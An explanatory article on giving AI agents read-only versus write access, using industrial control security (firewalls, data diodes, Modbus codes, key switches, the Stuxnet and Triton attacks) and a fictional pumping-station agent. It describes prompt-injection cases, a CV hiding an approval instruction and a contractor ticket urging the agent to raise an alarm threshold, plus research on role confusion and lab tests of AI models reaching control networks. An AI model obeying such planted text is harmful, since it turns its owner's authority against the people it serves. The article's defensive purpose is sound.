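# Separating Read and Write Privileges in AI Agent Tool Access

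## Observation, actuation and the agent that does both

Separating read and write privileges means letting a program look at a system without letting it change anything. Operators of waterworks, refineries and power stations have long kept the systems that record and display a process separate from those that can open a valve or stop a motor. Companies now connect AI agents to similar data and equipment. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to complete a task. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query, a web fetch or a command to a pump. One agent can have tools for both reading and writing, and it chooses which to use as it works.

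### How an agent works

A language model without tools takes in text and produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the resulting pattern, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one. Tools let the software carry out the steps itself.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, works. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with their descriptions, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a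 message for the user, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. By the time the user reads that message, the agent may already have changed files on the machine, and Bolin notes that these changes are often the main output.

A model accesses a file or runs a motor by producing text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Other software executes the call, so a check can refuse it before it runs. There is no comparable point for checking inputs. The user's request, the contents of a file, an error message and a page from a stranger's website all become text in the same growing prompt.

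Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for servers to offer tools to agents. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of July 28 put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 servers in the company's own directory. Under the MCP specification, a server responds to a listing request with each tool's name, the schema of its inputs and usually a description. The agent then sends a call and receives a result. A request to read a gauge is the same kind of message as a request to stop a pump. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its understanding of the conversation, but it also recommends that a person always be able to deny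 a call. Servers may attach notes about how a tool behaves, which the agent's software must treat as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

### Reading and writing

Observation, or reading, is obtaining information from a system without intending to change it. Actuation, or writing, is changing anything outside the agent, whether a record, a setting, a machine, or what another party knows. Including what another party knows makes this definition broader than everyday usage. For example, a text message to a colleague may not change any database of interest, but it changes what the colleague knows, and they may act on it.

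The read path is the full route by which information reaches the agent, and the write path is the full route by which the agent's output changes something. Either can include much more than a single tool. If a technician types a gauge reading into a ticket that the agent later reads, the technician is part of the read path. If the agent recommends closing a valve and a supervisor closes it, the supervisor is part of the write path, even though the agent has no tool that controls the valve.

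Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, made a similar distinction when classifying 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Stein sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyze it, and action tools that modify something external, which includes sending email. Perception tools were the largest group of published tools, at about 51%, while action tools made up 36%. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that can operate a browser or a whole computer. Downloads count installations, not calls, and Stein credited each installation of a server to every tool on it. The figures are therefore better evidence of what developers equip agents to do than of what agents actually do, though the former is more useful to someone deciding on access.

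### Confidentiality and integrity

Read access puts confidentiality (who learns what) at risk, while write access puts integrity (who can change what) at risk. Computer security has drawn this distinction since at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, separated the unauthorized release of information from its unauthorized modification. They observed that an intruder can modify information without ever seeing it. They listed denial of use, such as crashing the system, as a further category.

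Their airline example shows that the two kinds of permission can vary independently, since a reservation clerk can be allowed to change records that he cannot browse. The clerk needs to make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. The airline may still want to stop him from printing a full passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

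In a physical plant, integrity usually matters more than confidentiality. A leaked pressure record may embarrass the operator or help an intruder plan, but a wrong pressure setting can burst a main. Removing an agent's ability to change equipment does not make the data more confidential, however, because whatever the agent reads enters its prompt and can reappear in its answers.

### Least privilege

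The same 1975 paper gives the standard statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job."

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact by mistake, leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse, and shows designers where to put internal barriers. They did not present this or their other seven principles as absolute. They treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble, which someone should then check to see whether it matters. This is a fair standard for agents, since few useful ones will satisfy the rule exactly.

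### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits what a program can do. Determining on whose behalf it acts is a separate problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this problem with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's system directory held a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

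Every check worked as its designers intended. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. When someone gets a program to use authority on their behalf that they themselves lack, the program is a confused deputy.

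Stricter least privilege would have helped somewhat, because a compiler with permission for only the statistics file could not have destroyed the bills. But Hardy points out that the statistics file also needed protecting, and a user could just as easily have typed its name. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging output, the compiler would keep its own token for the statistics, and a file name alone would not open any file.

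### Prompt injection

An agent uses its owner's credentials while working on material that other people have written, so it is open to the same confusion. Prompt injection occurs when the agent follows text in that material as an instruction. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, only to a document that the system will read. The CV is untrusted content, meaning any material that someone outside the trusted group could have written.

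The article's title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack by making the database engine treat the input as data, whatever it contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which could be fixed, a language model is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit what a confused one can do. When an agent calls tools, the designer should assume that the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to them.

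Developers label each part of the prompt with a role, such as user or tool output, and train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models represent these roles internally. They wrapped identical text in different labels and trained classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran the classifiers on text whose style and label disagreed, the results followed the style, so text that sounded like a user's request registered as the user's even inside a tool-output label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

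Training helps against familiar attacks. In a separate test of 2025 models by Ye and colleagues, all but one resisted ordinary hidden commands at least 98% of the time. The researchers attribute this to models recognizing known patterns, so the result gives little assurance that models would resist a new form of attack.

A designer also cannot simply forbid the agent to act on anything it reads. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note that users often want an agent to pick up new instructions as it works. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change how an agent behaves. An agent summarizing one software issue may find that it depends on a second and reasonably decide to cover both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current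 agents cannot reliably determine the text's source.

### Why agents strain least privilege

Least privilege requires someone to know what the job is. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can request permissions to match, and a reviewer can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program for a reviewer to inspect. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. By then its prompt contains text from other people, so software that uses the prompt to work out the new permissions may be relying on an attacker's text. Wiping the prompt first would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

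The easy approach is to grant everything that any task might need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common type of credential. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools on that repository. But a credential limited to that task would be too narrow for the next one, which might be to fix some code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers give agents broad sets of tools and credentials at the start because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

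Excess access is also more dangerous in an agent than in ordinary software, because an agent receives instructions and data through a single text channel. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional computers keep code and data in the same memory, which has been a root cause of software vulnerabilities, and that agents blur the two further because text drives their planning. A conventional program will generally leave an unused permission alone unless someone alters or subverts its code, whereas an agent may start using one because of a sentence on a web page.

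### An example: the pumping station

In this fictional example, a water utility runs a pumping station that lifts treated water to a hilltop reservoir. The utility has installed an agent with twelve tools to help the shift operator and the maintenance planner deal with faults.

| Tool | What it handles at the station |
|---|---|
| Read sensor history | Past pressures, flows and motor temperatures |
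| Read the alarm log | Alarms, with the time of each |
| Read maintenance tickets | Fault reports and repair notes, some written by contractors |
| Query the asset database | Make, age and parts of each pump |
| Fetch web pages | Manufacturers' manuals and service bulletins |
| Run shell commands | Calculations and charts on the agent's server |
| Draft a work order | The text of a repair request |
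| Submit a work order | The maintenance team's job queue |
| Message the shift operator | A text on the control-room screen |
| Change a pump setpoint | The pressure a pump works to maintain |
| Restart a pump | A pump that has stopped |
| Edit an alarm threshold | The value at which an alarm sounds |

One morning the planner asks the agent why Pump 2 stopped twice overnight and tells it to arrange a repair. The agent finds two high-temperature alarms in the log, a week of rising motor temperature in the sensor history, and a mention of a recent bearing replacement in a contractor's ticket. It checks the manufacturer's manual online, drafts and submits a work order, and messages the operator. It doesn't use the last three tools in the table, but it might need any of them for another request.

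Suppose the contractor's ticket also contains an instruction to raise the temperature alarm threshold on this model of pump. The instruction might be sound advice, a mistake or an attack, and the agent has no reliable way to tell which. The agent has authority over alarm thresholds, although the contractor does not. If the agent follows the instruction, the change goes through on the utility's own credentials, as the debugging output did at Tymshare, and Pump 2 can overheat without triggering an alarm.

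As a safeguard, plant engineers usually prevent the systems that monitor pumps from controlling them. This works well for a display or data recorder, which handles every reading the same way. The agent's next action, however, depends on what it has just read, and some of its tools can control the pumps. Which parts of the plant's separation between monitoring and control still work when an agent does the monitoring?

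## How industrial plants separate monitoring from control

Industrial plants separate monitoring from control with a series of barriers, from the layout of the network to a key in the front of a controller. These barriers protect operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes most of them. The guide is advisory, but power companies in North America must also follow binding standards from the reliability body NERC, including one on network architecture. NERC fined a US company $10 million in 2019 for security violations. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide that may add advice on AI, but the 2023 edition remains current.

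Plants depend on barriers partly because many of their devices lack adequate security of their own. Stouffer and colleagues note that many industrial protocols have no authentication, so a device may accept commands from anyone who can reach it. Equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and older devices may lack the computing power for modern security features. Strict logins can also be dangerous, since an operator may not have time to type a password in an emergency.

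### The Purdue levels

The Purdue model, which the International Society of Automation first published in 1992, sorts a plant's systems by their distance from the physical process. The pumping station would fit roughly as follows.

| Level | Usual contents | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Pressure and temperature sensors, motors, valves |
| 1 | Controllers | The controller that runs the pumps |
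| 2 | Supervisory systems | The SCADA server and the shift operator's screen |
| 3 | Site operations | The history server, which stores past readings |
| 4 | Site business systems | Maintenance tickets, work orders, the asset database |
| 5 | Company-wide network | Email and the internet connection |

The controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that directly drives the equipment. It compares the measured pressure with the setpoint and adjusts the pump to reduce the difference. Operators watch and command a dispersed plant through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings from the controller and sends it new setpoints.

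The main rule is that firewalls should permit connections only between adjacent levels. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of blocking a level 4 device from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. If the utility runs its agent on a level 4 server, next to the ticket system, the agent's tools for changing a setpoint, restarting a pump and editing an alarm threshold need a route that skips at least one level. The utility would have to make an exception to the rule to install them.

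The levels do not themselves separate reading from writing. The SCADA server at level 2 does both over the same link, because an operator who sees a pressure problem has to be able to correct it. The adjacency rule limits which machines can send anything to the controller, while other mechanisms determine what they may send.

### Zones and conduits

Two pumps at the same Purdue level may need very different protection. The IEC 62443 standards, which grew out of work by the International Society of Automation, therefore group equipment with the same security needs into zones. A controlled connection between two zones is called a conduit. The pumping station might put its pump controller in one zone, its emergency shutdown equipment in another and its security cameras in a third, with conduits only where data has to pass.

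Engineers write the rules for a conduit by mapping which devices need to exchange data, permitting that traffic and denying everything else. If nobody knows what traffic the plant needs, Stouffer and colleagues suggest temporarily allowing and recording all traffic, then reviewing the logs, which can reveal undocumented connections. This approach is feasible because plant traffic is more repetitive than office traffic. A SCADA server typically asks the same controllers for the same values all day, so an unfamiliar message is easy to notice.

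Engineers also have to classify each system by what it can do, whatever its usual job. Most plants install asset management systems to monitor the health of sensors and valves, for example, but many of these systems can also change the configuration of those devices. Stouffer and colleagues advise controlling such a system according to its ability to manipulate the process. Classifying it as a monitoring system would leave a write path open.

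A conduit does not restrict movement within a zone, so an intruder who controls one machine in the pump zone can try to break into the others there. An attacker may also exploit a weakness in a protocol that the conduit allows.

### The buffer network and the copied history

Office staff need plant data for billing, planning and maintenance. If they queried the history server at level 3 directly, each of their computers would need a connection into the plant. Plants usually avoid this by putting a buffer network, called a demilitarized zone (DMZ), between levels 3 and 4. All traffic between the office and the plant has to go through services in the DMZ.

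One of those services is a copy of the plant's history. The history server sends each new reading to a second server in the buffer, and office users query the copy. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, shows this arrangement in its diagrams of typical plants. At the pumping station, the agent could read last week's motor temperatures from the copy without contacting anything at level 3 or below. An intruder who took over the copy could read the data and falsify what the office sees, but could not reach the original records or the pumps as long as the link carried only outgoing readings.

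A badly configured database link can let someone at the far end alter the original data. Even an ordinary outgoing connection carries replies, and a compromised plant computer can receive instructions through them. Stouffer and colleagues report that plants vary considerably in how they control outgoing traffic, and recommend rules as strict as those for incoming traffic.

Besides the copied history, which was meant for observation, the buffer often contains a write path. In the plants Dragos describes, an engineer commonly connects from an office workstation to a machine in the buffer, then uses remote desktop software to reach plant computers at level 3 or 2. Anyone who steals the engineer's credentials can follow the same route.

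### Unidirectional gateways

A firewall filters traffic using software rules, which an administrator can get wrong. A unidirectional gateway, or data diode, uses hardware to let data pass in only one direction. Scott explains in *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* that it does this by physically disconnecting the transmitting or the receiving side of the connection. In the version that OT Security Notes (2026) illustrates, a transmitter on the plant side sends light through an optical fiber to a receiver on the office side, and no fiber runs back. An intruder on the office side therefore cannot reconfigure the gateway to send commands to the plant.

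A one-way link is difficult to use because most software needs to both send and receive. TCP, the protocol that carries most network traffic, requires the two computers to exchange opening messages, after which the receiver acknowledges the data it gets. If no acknowledgment arrives, the sender retransmits and eventually gives up. Across a one-way link, the opening message never gets an answer, so the connection never starts. Many industrial protocols also require a client to send a request to read a value, and a link that blocks everything going into the plant blocks that request.

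Proxies on each side make up for the missing direction. At the pumping station, the process would work like this:

1. A proxy on the plant side queries the history server in the ordinary two-way manner and acknowledges what it receives.
2. It extracts the readings and repackages them in a form that needs no reply.
3. The transmitter sends them across the fiber.
4. A proxy on the office side checks what arrived and writes the readings into a copy of the history.
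5. The agent queries the copy, which can answer because both are on the office side.

The office proxy cannot request missing data, so designers typically have the plant side send data more than once or add error-correction data. Transfer methods vary with the type of traffic. OT Security Notes lists direct transfer for UDP (a simpler protocol that needs no acknowledgments), store-and-forward for files, and specialized replication for databases.

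The agent could still investigate Pump 2 this way, but only with readings that the plant had been set up to send. It could not request a faster sampling rate while a fault was developing. If the gateway were its only connection to the plant, its setpoint, restart and threshold tools would stop working. Its tool for messaging the shift operator would also stop working, because its messages appear on a control-room screen inside the plant.

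Where a gateway sits also affects what it protects. Stouffer and colleagues point out that a gateway between levels 2 and 3 can protect levels 0 to 2 from an attack that begins at level 3 or above. But the plant still needs software updates, new setpoints and repairs, which have to enter by another route that the gateway doesn't control.

### Read and write commands in Modbus

Where two-way traffic has to continue, a filter can inspect each message and pass only those that read. Modbus, an industrial protocol that dates from 1979, makes this fairly easy. A client sends a request, and the first byte of its content is a function code that tells the device what to do. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) defines the public codes, including these:

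| Function code | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Read on/off values or numeric registers |
| 5, 6, 15, 16 | Write on/off values or numeric registers |
| 22 | Change selected bits in a register |
| 23 | Read and write registers in one request |
| 8 | Run diagnostics (serial lines only) |
| 65–72, 100–110 | Whatever the user or manufacturer defines |

If the pumping station's pressure setpoint is stored in a numeric register, code 3 reads it and code 6 replaces it. A filter can distinguish the two requests by their codes, without any information about pumps or why the client sent the requests. Tool calls under the Model Context Protocol have no equivalent code.

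Dragos describes plants that put "read-only" firewalls in front of their safety controllers. The firewall parses Modbus or a similar protocol and blocks attempts to set the controller's outputs, as well as the manufacturer's programming service. Engineers have to walk to a workstation behind the firewall to change the safety program, which Dragos considers tolerable because such changes are infrequent.

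A filter should list the codes it permits, since a list of forbidden codes is easy to get wrong. Code 23 has "read" in its name but also writes, and user-defined codes could do anything. Code 8 runs diagnostics, which according to the specification generally don't disturb the device's running program, but one of its sub-codes forces the device into a listen-only mode, in which it stops responding and a timer locks its controls off until a restart command arrives.

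Read-only labels on data are less dependable than blocking write codes. Modbus divides data into four tables, two read-only and two writable, but Modbus-IDA allows manufacturers to map all four onto the same memory and calls this "very common". A value in a read-only table may therefore also be writable through another table, and blocking write codes protects it even then.

The device checks that it supports the function code and that the address and value are valid, but basic Modbus cannot verify who sent the request. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* include a newer variant, Modbus Security, which uses digital certificates to identify both ends and detect tampering. This complements filtering, because a certificate can show that a request came from the SCADA server but not whether that server has been compromised.

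### Select before operate

DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water utilities, can divide a command into two messages. The control center first sends a select message that specifies an output, such as the circuit breaker for Pump 2, and the operation to perform. The remote device checks the request, repeats it back and starts a timer. The control center then sends an operate message. The device acts only if this message matches the selection and arrives before the timer runs out.

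The select-and-operate exchange catches a corrupted message or a command that reaches the wrong output. It gives little protection against an attacker, since anyone who can send the select message can usually send the operate message too, and no second party has to agree. DNP3 also has a direct operate command that skips the selection, so engineers who want the exchange's protection must configure devices to refuse that command.

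### Key switches

Many controllers have a physical key switch with positions such as "Run" and "Program". In the Run position, the controller runs its existing program and blocks changes to it. To change the program, someone has to go to the cabinet and turn the key. Stouffer and colleagues recommend keeping the keys of controllers and safety systems in Run except during active programming.

The key switch mainly protects the program. On many controllers, an operator can still change a setpoint with the key in Run, because the plant has to keep working. Nobody can turn the key remotely, but a person on site can turn it to Program and forget to turn it back. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) relays one manufacturer's advice to display an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in Program.

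A key switch also gives weaker protection than a missing fiber. Software in the controller usually reads the key's position and decides what to refuse, so a flaw in that software can undermine the protection. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2020) reported flaws in the network module of a widely used safety controller that attackers could exploit, even with the key in Run, to disrupt the controller or prepare a later attack on its logic.

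### Independent safety systems

A safety system brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous threshold. It has its own sensors, logic and means of acting, such as a valve that cuts off fuel. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system so that one failure cannot disable both. Some safety controllers add internal checks. The Triconex model that Dragos examined runs the same logic on three processors, and if one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service.

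Suppose the pumping station has a temperature switch that cuts power to Pump 2's motor if the motor overheats, and the switch isn't connected to the controller or the SCADA server. If the agent followed the contractor's ticket and raised the alarm threshold, the operator would lose the warning, but the switch would still stop the motor. A pressure relief valve is a simpler device that works on the same principle, opening at its rated pressure whatever setpoint a computer has sent.

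Not every plant keeps its safety controllers separate from the control network. Connecting them lets operators see safety measurements on the same screen as everything else, and it saves wiring. Dragos calls this arrangement typical but insecure, because an intruder on the control network can then attack the safety controller directly. The alternatives are a read-only firewall, a data diode or a fully separate safety network, though full separation prevents plants from using safety sensors for everyday control.

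### Four failures

Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, targeted the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges. While it altered how the centrifuges ran, it showed operators readings recorded during normal operation. The operators had a working write path and could have shut the machines down, but they saw no reason to on their screens. A read-only link would also have carried the false readings. Stouffer and colleagues note that many devices at level 0 cannot authenticate the measurements they send, and suggest a separate network for monitoring the sensors of the most critical processes. Comparing two independent measurements can reveal a false reading that operators would miss if they had only one.

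In Ukraine in December 2015, attackers cut power to more than 225,000 customers. They used stolen credentials to take over operators' workstations remotely and opened circuit breakers from the operators' consoles. Stouffer and colleagues record malicious breaker operations at over 50 regional substations. A filter that blocked writes from monitoring systems would not have helped, because these consoles were meant to have write access. The attackers also erased files on at least one operator interface and corrupted the firmware of devices that linked substations to the network, which made it harder to restore remote control. Separating monitoring from control reduces the number of machines that can issue commands, but it makes each remaining one a more valuable target.

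In the 2017 Triton case, attackers got past the last barrier and reached the Triconex safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They moved through the office network and then the plant network, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*. Dragos found that they had disguised their program as the manufacturer's software for analyzing the safety system's logs, so a tool for changing the controller looked like one for reading from it.

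The key could still have stopped the attackers. A US government advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE states that the malware needed the key in Program to deliver its payload, and Dragos found that the plant had been running with the key in that position. In Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats*, a Schneider Electric official attributed this to human error. Turning the key back to Run afterwards might not have been enough, so it needed to be in the right position before the attack, when nobody had a particular reason to check it. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes another US report, which found that the malware let attackers read and write the controller's memory and run code with the key in any position, including Run.

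The safety system failed safely, shutting the process down when its processors detected that their code did not match. The damage could have been much worse if the attackers had quietly disabled the safety system and then manipulated the process. US analysts quoted in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert warned of this combination, but noted that a degraded safety system does not by itself cause a working process to malfunction.

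Some failures involved no attacker. A ping sweep sends a short message to every address on a network to find out which devices answer. During one sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm whose controller had been on standby swung around 180 degrees. Another sweep, done to inventory equipment, froze a system at a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its SCADA system and locked it up, which left the utility unable to send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

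The people running the sweeps intended only to read information, but the sweeps still affected the equipment. The cases are old, but much of the equipment in plants is also old. Stouffer and colleagues recommend testing scanning tools on offline equipment first, and describe monitoring that listens to a copy of the network's traffic without sending anything. Reading from the copied history has the same advantage for the pumping station's agent, because repeated queries would burden only the copy.

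### Five conditions for separation

Taken together, the mechanisms and their failures imply five conditions for keeping an observer from becoming a controller.

1. The commands form a short, fixed list. A Modbus filter works because one byte identifies the operation and engineers can decide in advance which values to permit. They can refuse everything else, including codes that nobody has defined yet. If a command could contain an arbitrary program or a paragraph of text, the filter would have to work out what it meant. The ping sweeps add a requirement, which is that engineers must know how the actual equipment reacts to each message they permit.

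2. The plant has a known topology. A barrier protects only the routes that cross it, so engineers need to know every route from the observer to the equipment. In 2000, a rejected job applicant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio transmitter to interfere with sewage pumping stations on as many as 46 occasions, releasing about 264,000 gallons of sewage. A firewall on the office network would have been irrelevant to that radio link. Plants do not always meet this condition. Dragos warns that safety systems often have more connections than their operators realize.

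3. Enforcement sits outside the observer. If an intruder takes over the copied history server, the gateway still blocks commands, because nothing on that server controls the gateway. Triton shows what happens when the limit depends on the component under attack, since malware inside the controller could disregard the key. The enforcing device also needs someone to watch its state, or a key left in the wrong position can go unnoticed.

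4. Physical limits restrict what each command can do. A relief valve or an independent temperature switch contains the damage when someone misuses a legitimate write path. In 2013, an intruder gained remote access to the computer that controlled the Bowman Dam in New York and could view its water levels, but could not move the sluice gate because staff had disconnected its control for maintenance. Limits on single commands have a gap, however. Opening a breaker is a normal operation, and the harm in Ukraine came from opening many of them.

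5. The observer does not take orders from its data. A history server stores a motor temperature of 40 degrees or 400 degrees in the same way, and neither number can make it send a command. Controllers and safety systems do respond to data, but only in ways that an engineer has programmed. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008, a software update reset data on the control system, and the safety systems mistook the missing values for a drop in cooling water. They shut the plant down for 48 hours. The false data triggered the wrong response at the wrong time, but it could not invent a new one.

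A plant can partly compensate for weakness in one condition with strength in another. A unidirectional gateway makes Condition 1 less important on its own link because it blocks incoming commands in any format. Condition 2 then matters more, since a single forgotten modem would defeat the gateway's purpose. Engineers can satisfy Conditions 1 to 4 by installing or inspecting equipment, but Condition 5 depends on how the observer itself works, so a gateway, filter or key switch would not satisfy it.

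## Deciding how much access the agent needs

A utility cannot stop an agent from acting on what it reads, but it can decide which actions the agent can take. It has more options than read or write access, and it can choose separately for each duty, so a mistake about alarm thresholds and a mistake in a chart need not have equally wide effects.

### Five levels of access

| Level | What the agent can do | What this protects | What it costs |
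|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exported copy | Query data that the plant has sent out | The live system, which the agent cannot reach | The data may be old or incomplete |
| 2. Live reading | Query the live system | Settings, if the connection really refuses writes | A lasting connection inward, and extra load on equipment |
| 3. Drafting | Write a proposal that a person carries out | Everything the proposal concerns, until that person acts | The person's time |
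| 4. Approved changes | Submit a change that software applies once a person approves it | The system, from changes that a reviewer would catch | Waiting, and a connection that can write |
| 5. Changes within limits | Make changes alone, inside fixed bounds | Whatever lies outside the bounds | Nobody checks each change |

Levels 1 and 2 cover reading, and levels 3 to 5 cover writing. A duty can involve both, as when an agent reads a copy at level 1 and drafts a proposal at level 3.

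At level 1, the agent sees only what the plant exports, but the exported copy is worth stealing. An attacker can use a central collection of operational data to plan a more precise attack, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies.

Level 2 provides current values and lets the agent ask for readings that nobody thought to export. But the plant has to keep a connection open to an outside machine, and an intruder could use that connection. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports tests that the consulting firm Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, and got from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network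 in just over 16 minutes. A laboratory has no operators defending a live process, so the result may overstate the danger to a well-run plant. Still, an intruder who takes over an agent with live access starts closer to the controller.

Level 3 is harder to classify than it looks. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) sorts tools into three tiers of risk. Low-risk tools only read or affect the agent's own working notes, medium-risk tools make reversible changes, and high-risk tools do something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving a transfer of value. Two people labeled the same tools and disagreed about cases such as creating a draft, which could be low or medium risk. Iyer and Babu settled such disagreements by choosing the higher tier. A draft's risk depends largely on where it goes. A draft in the agent's own folder affects nobody, but one in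 a shared queue changes what other people know, and a hurried technician may mistake it for an instruction.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who makes the change. At level 3, a supervisor reads the proposal and enters the new value using their own access. At level 4, the supervisor approves the proposal and software applies exactly what they saw. This is faster and avoids typing errors, but the software needs write access to the equipment. Developers also usually have to set up the approval step themselves. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits that connect agents to MCP tools had no approval step by default.

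At level 5, the limits replace the reviewer used at level 4. They might specify which pump the agent can adjust, the range of pressures, the largest single step and the number of changes per hour. The hourly limit guards against harm from many commands that each look normal, like the breaker openings in Ukraine. Engineers have to get the limits right in advance, since the agent may eventually try anything the limits permit.

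A sensible rule is to choose the lowest level at which the duty still gets done. Iyer and Babu give a way to express what "still gets done" is worth. Their method scores each sequence of tools that would reach the goal and prefers the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Here a low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. A sequence's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and the method picks the sequence with the lowest score. The operator chooses λ, which sets how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk. Four low-risk steps score 4 and a single high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ, so the method picks the longer sequence once λ exceeds 0.75. When λ is zero, it always picks the shortest sequence. The method helps only when a safer sequence reaches the same goal, and an agent can't restart a pump with read-only tools.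 Restricting access therefore hinders some duties much more than others, which is a reason to set access levels separately for each duty.

### Levels for the pumping station

The agent's twelve tools serve ten duties.

| Duty | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review past readings and alarms | 1 | Last night's faults don't require live values |
| Consult manufacturers' manuals | 1 | The utility can store the manuals for its own pumps |
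| Read tickets and the asset database | 2 | These are office systems, and an old copy could lead to a duplicate repair |
| Draft a work order | 3 | The planner can correct it before anyone relies on it |
| Change a pump setpoint | 3 | The operator already has the controls and knows the current demand |
| Restart a stopped pump | 3 | The pump may have stopped for a good reason |
| Edit an alarm threshold | 3 | A mistake removes a warning and stays hidden until the next fault |
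| Submit a work order | 4 | It commits a crew's time, and the planner can check it in a minute |
| Run calculations and draw charts | 5 | An isolated workspace with no network connection contains the effects |
| Message the shift operator | 5 | A warning loses its value while it waits for approval |

With this allocation, the agent can do nearly everything it did for Pump 2 in the original example, and the planner needs to approve only the work order.

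The three pump commands are at level 3 because level 4 would gain little. The shift operator already sits at a screen that can restart a pump, so an approval button would save only a few seconds, and it would require the utility to keep a write connection open from its office network into the plant. Without that connection, the utility can use a unidirectional gateway for the readings. The agent's drafts and messages can then appear on a separate display beside the operator's screen, with no link to the SCADA server. The limits on messages would include an hourly maximum and a label showing that they come from the agent.

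If the agent decides, based on the contractor's ticket, that the alarm threshold should be raised, at level 3 it can only draft the change. The engineer who receives the draft can compare the proposed threshold with the motor's rated temperature or phone the contractor. A busy engineer might still be convinced by a well-written draft, but the agent cannot silence the alarm by itself.

A station with nobody on shift at night would have a stronger case for automatic restarts, but the controller can meet that need without an agent. It can run a fixed program that tries to restart the pump once or twice and then locks it off. CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they adopt a more complex AI system.

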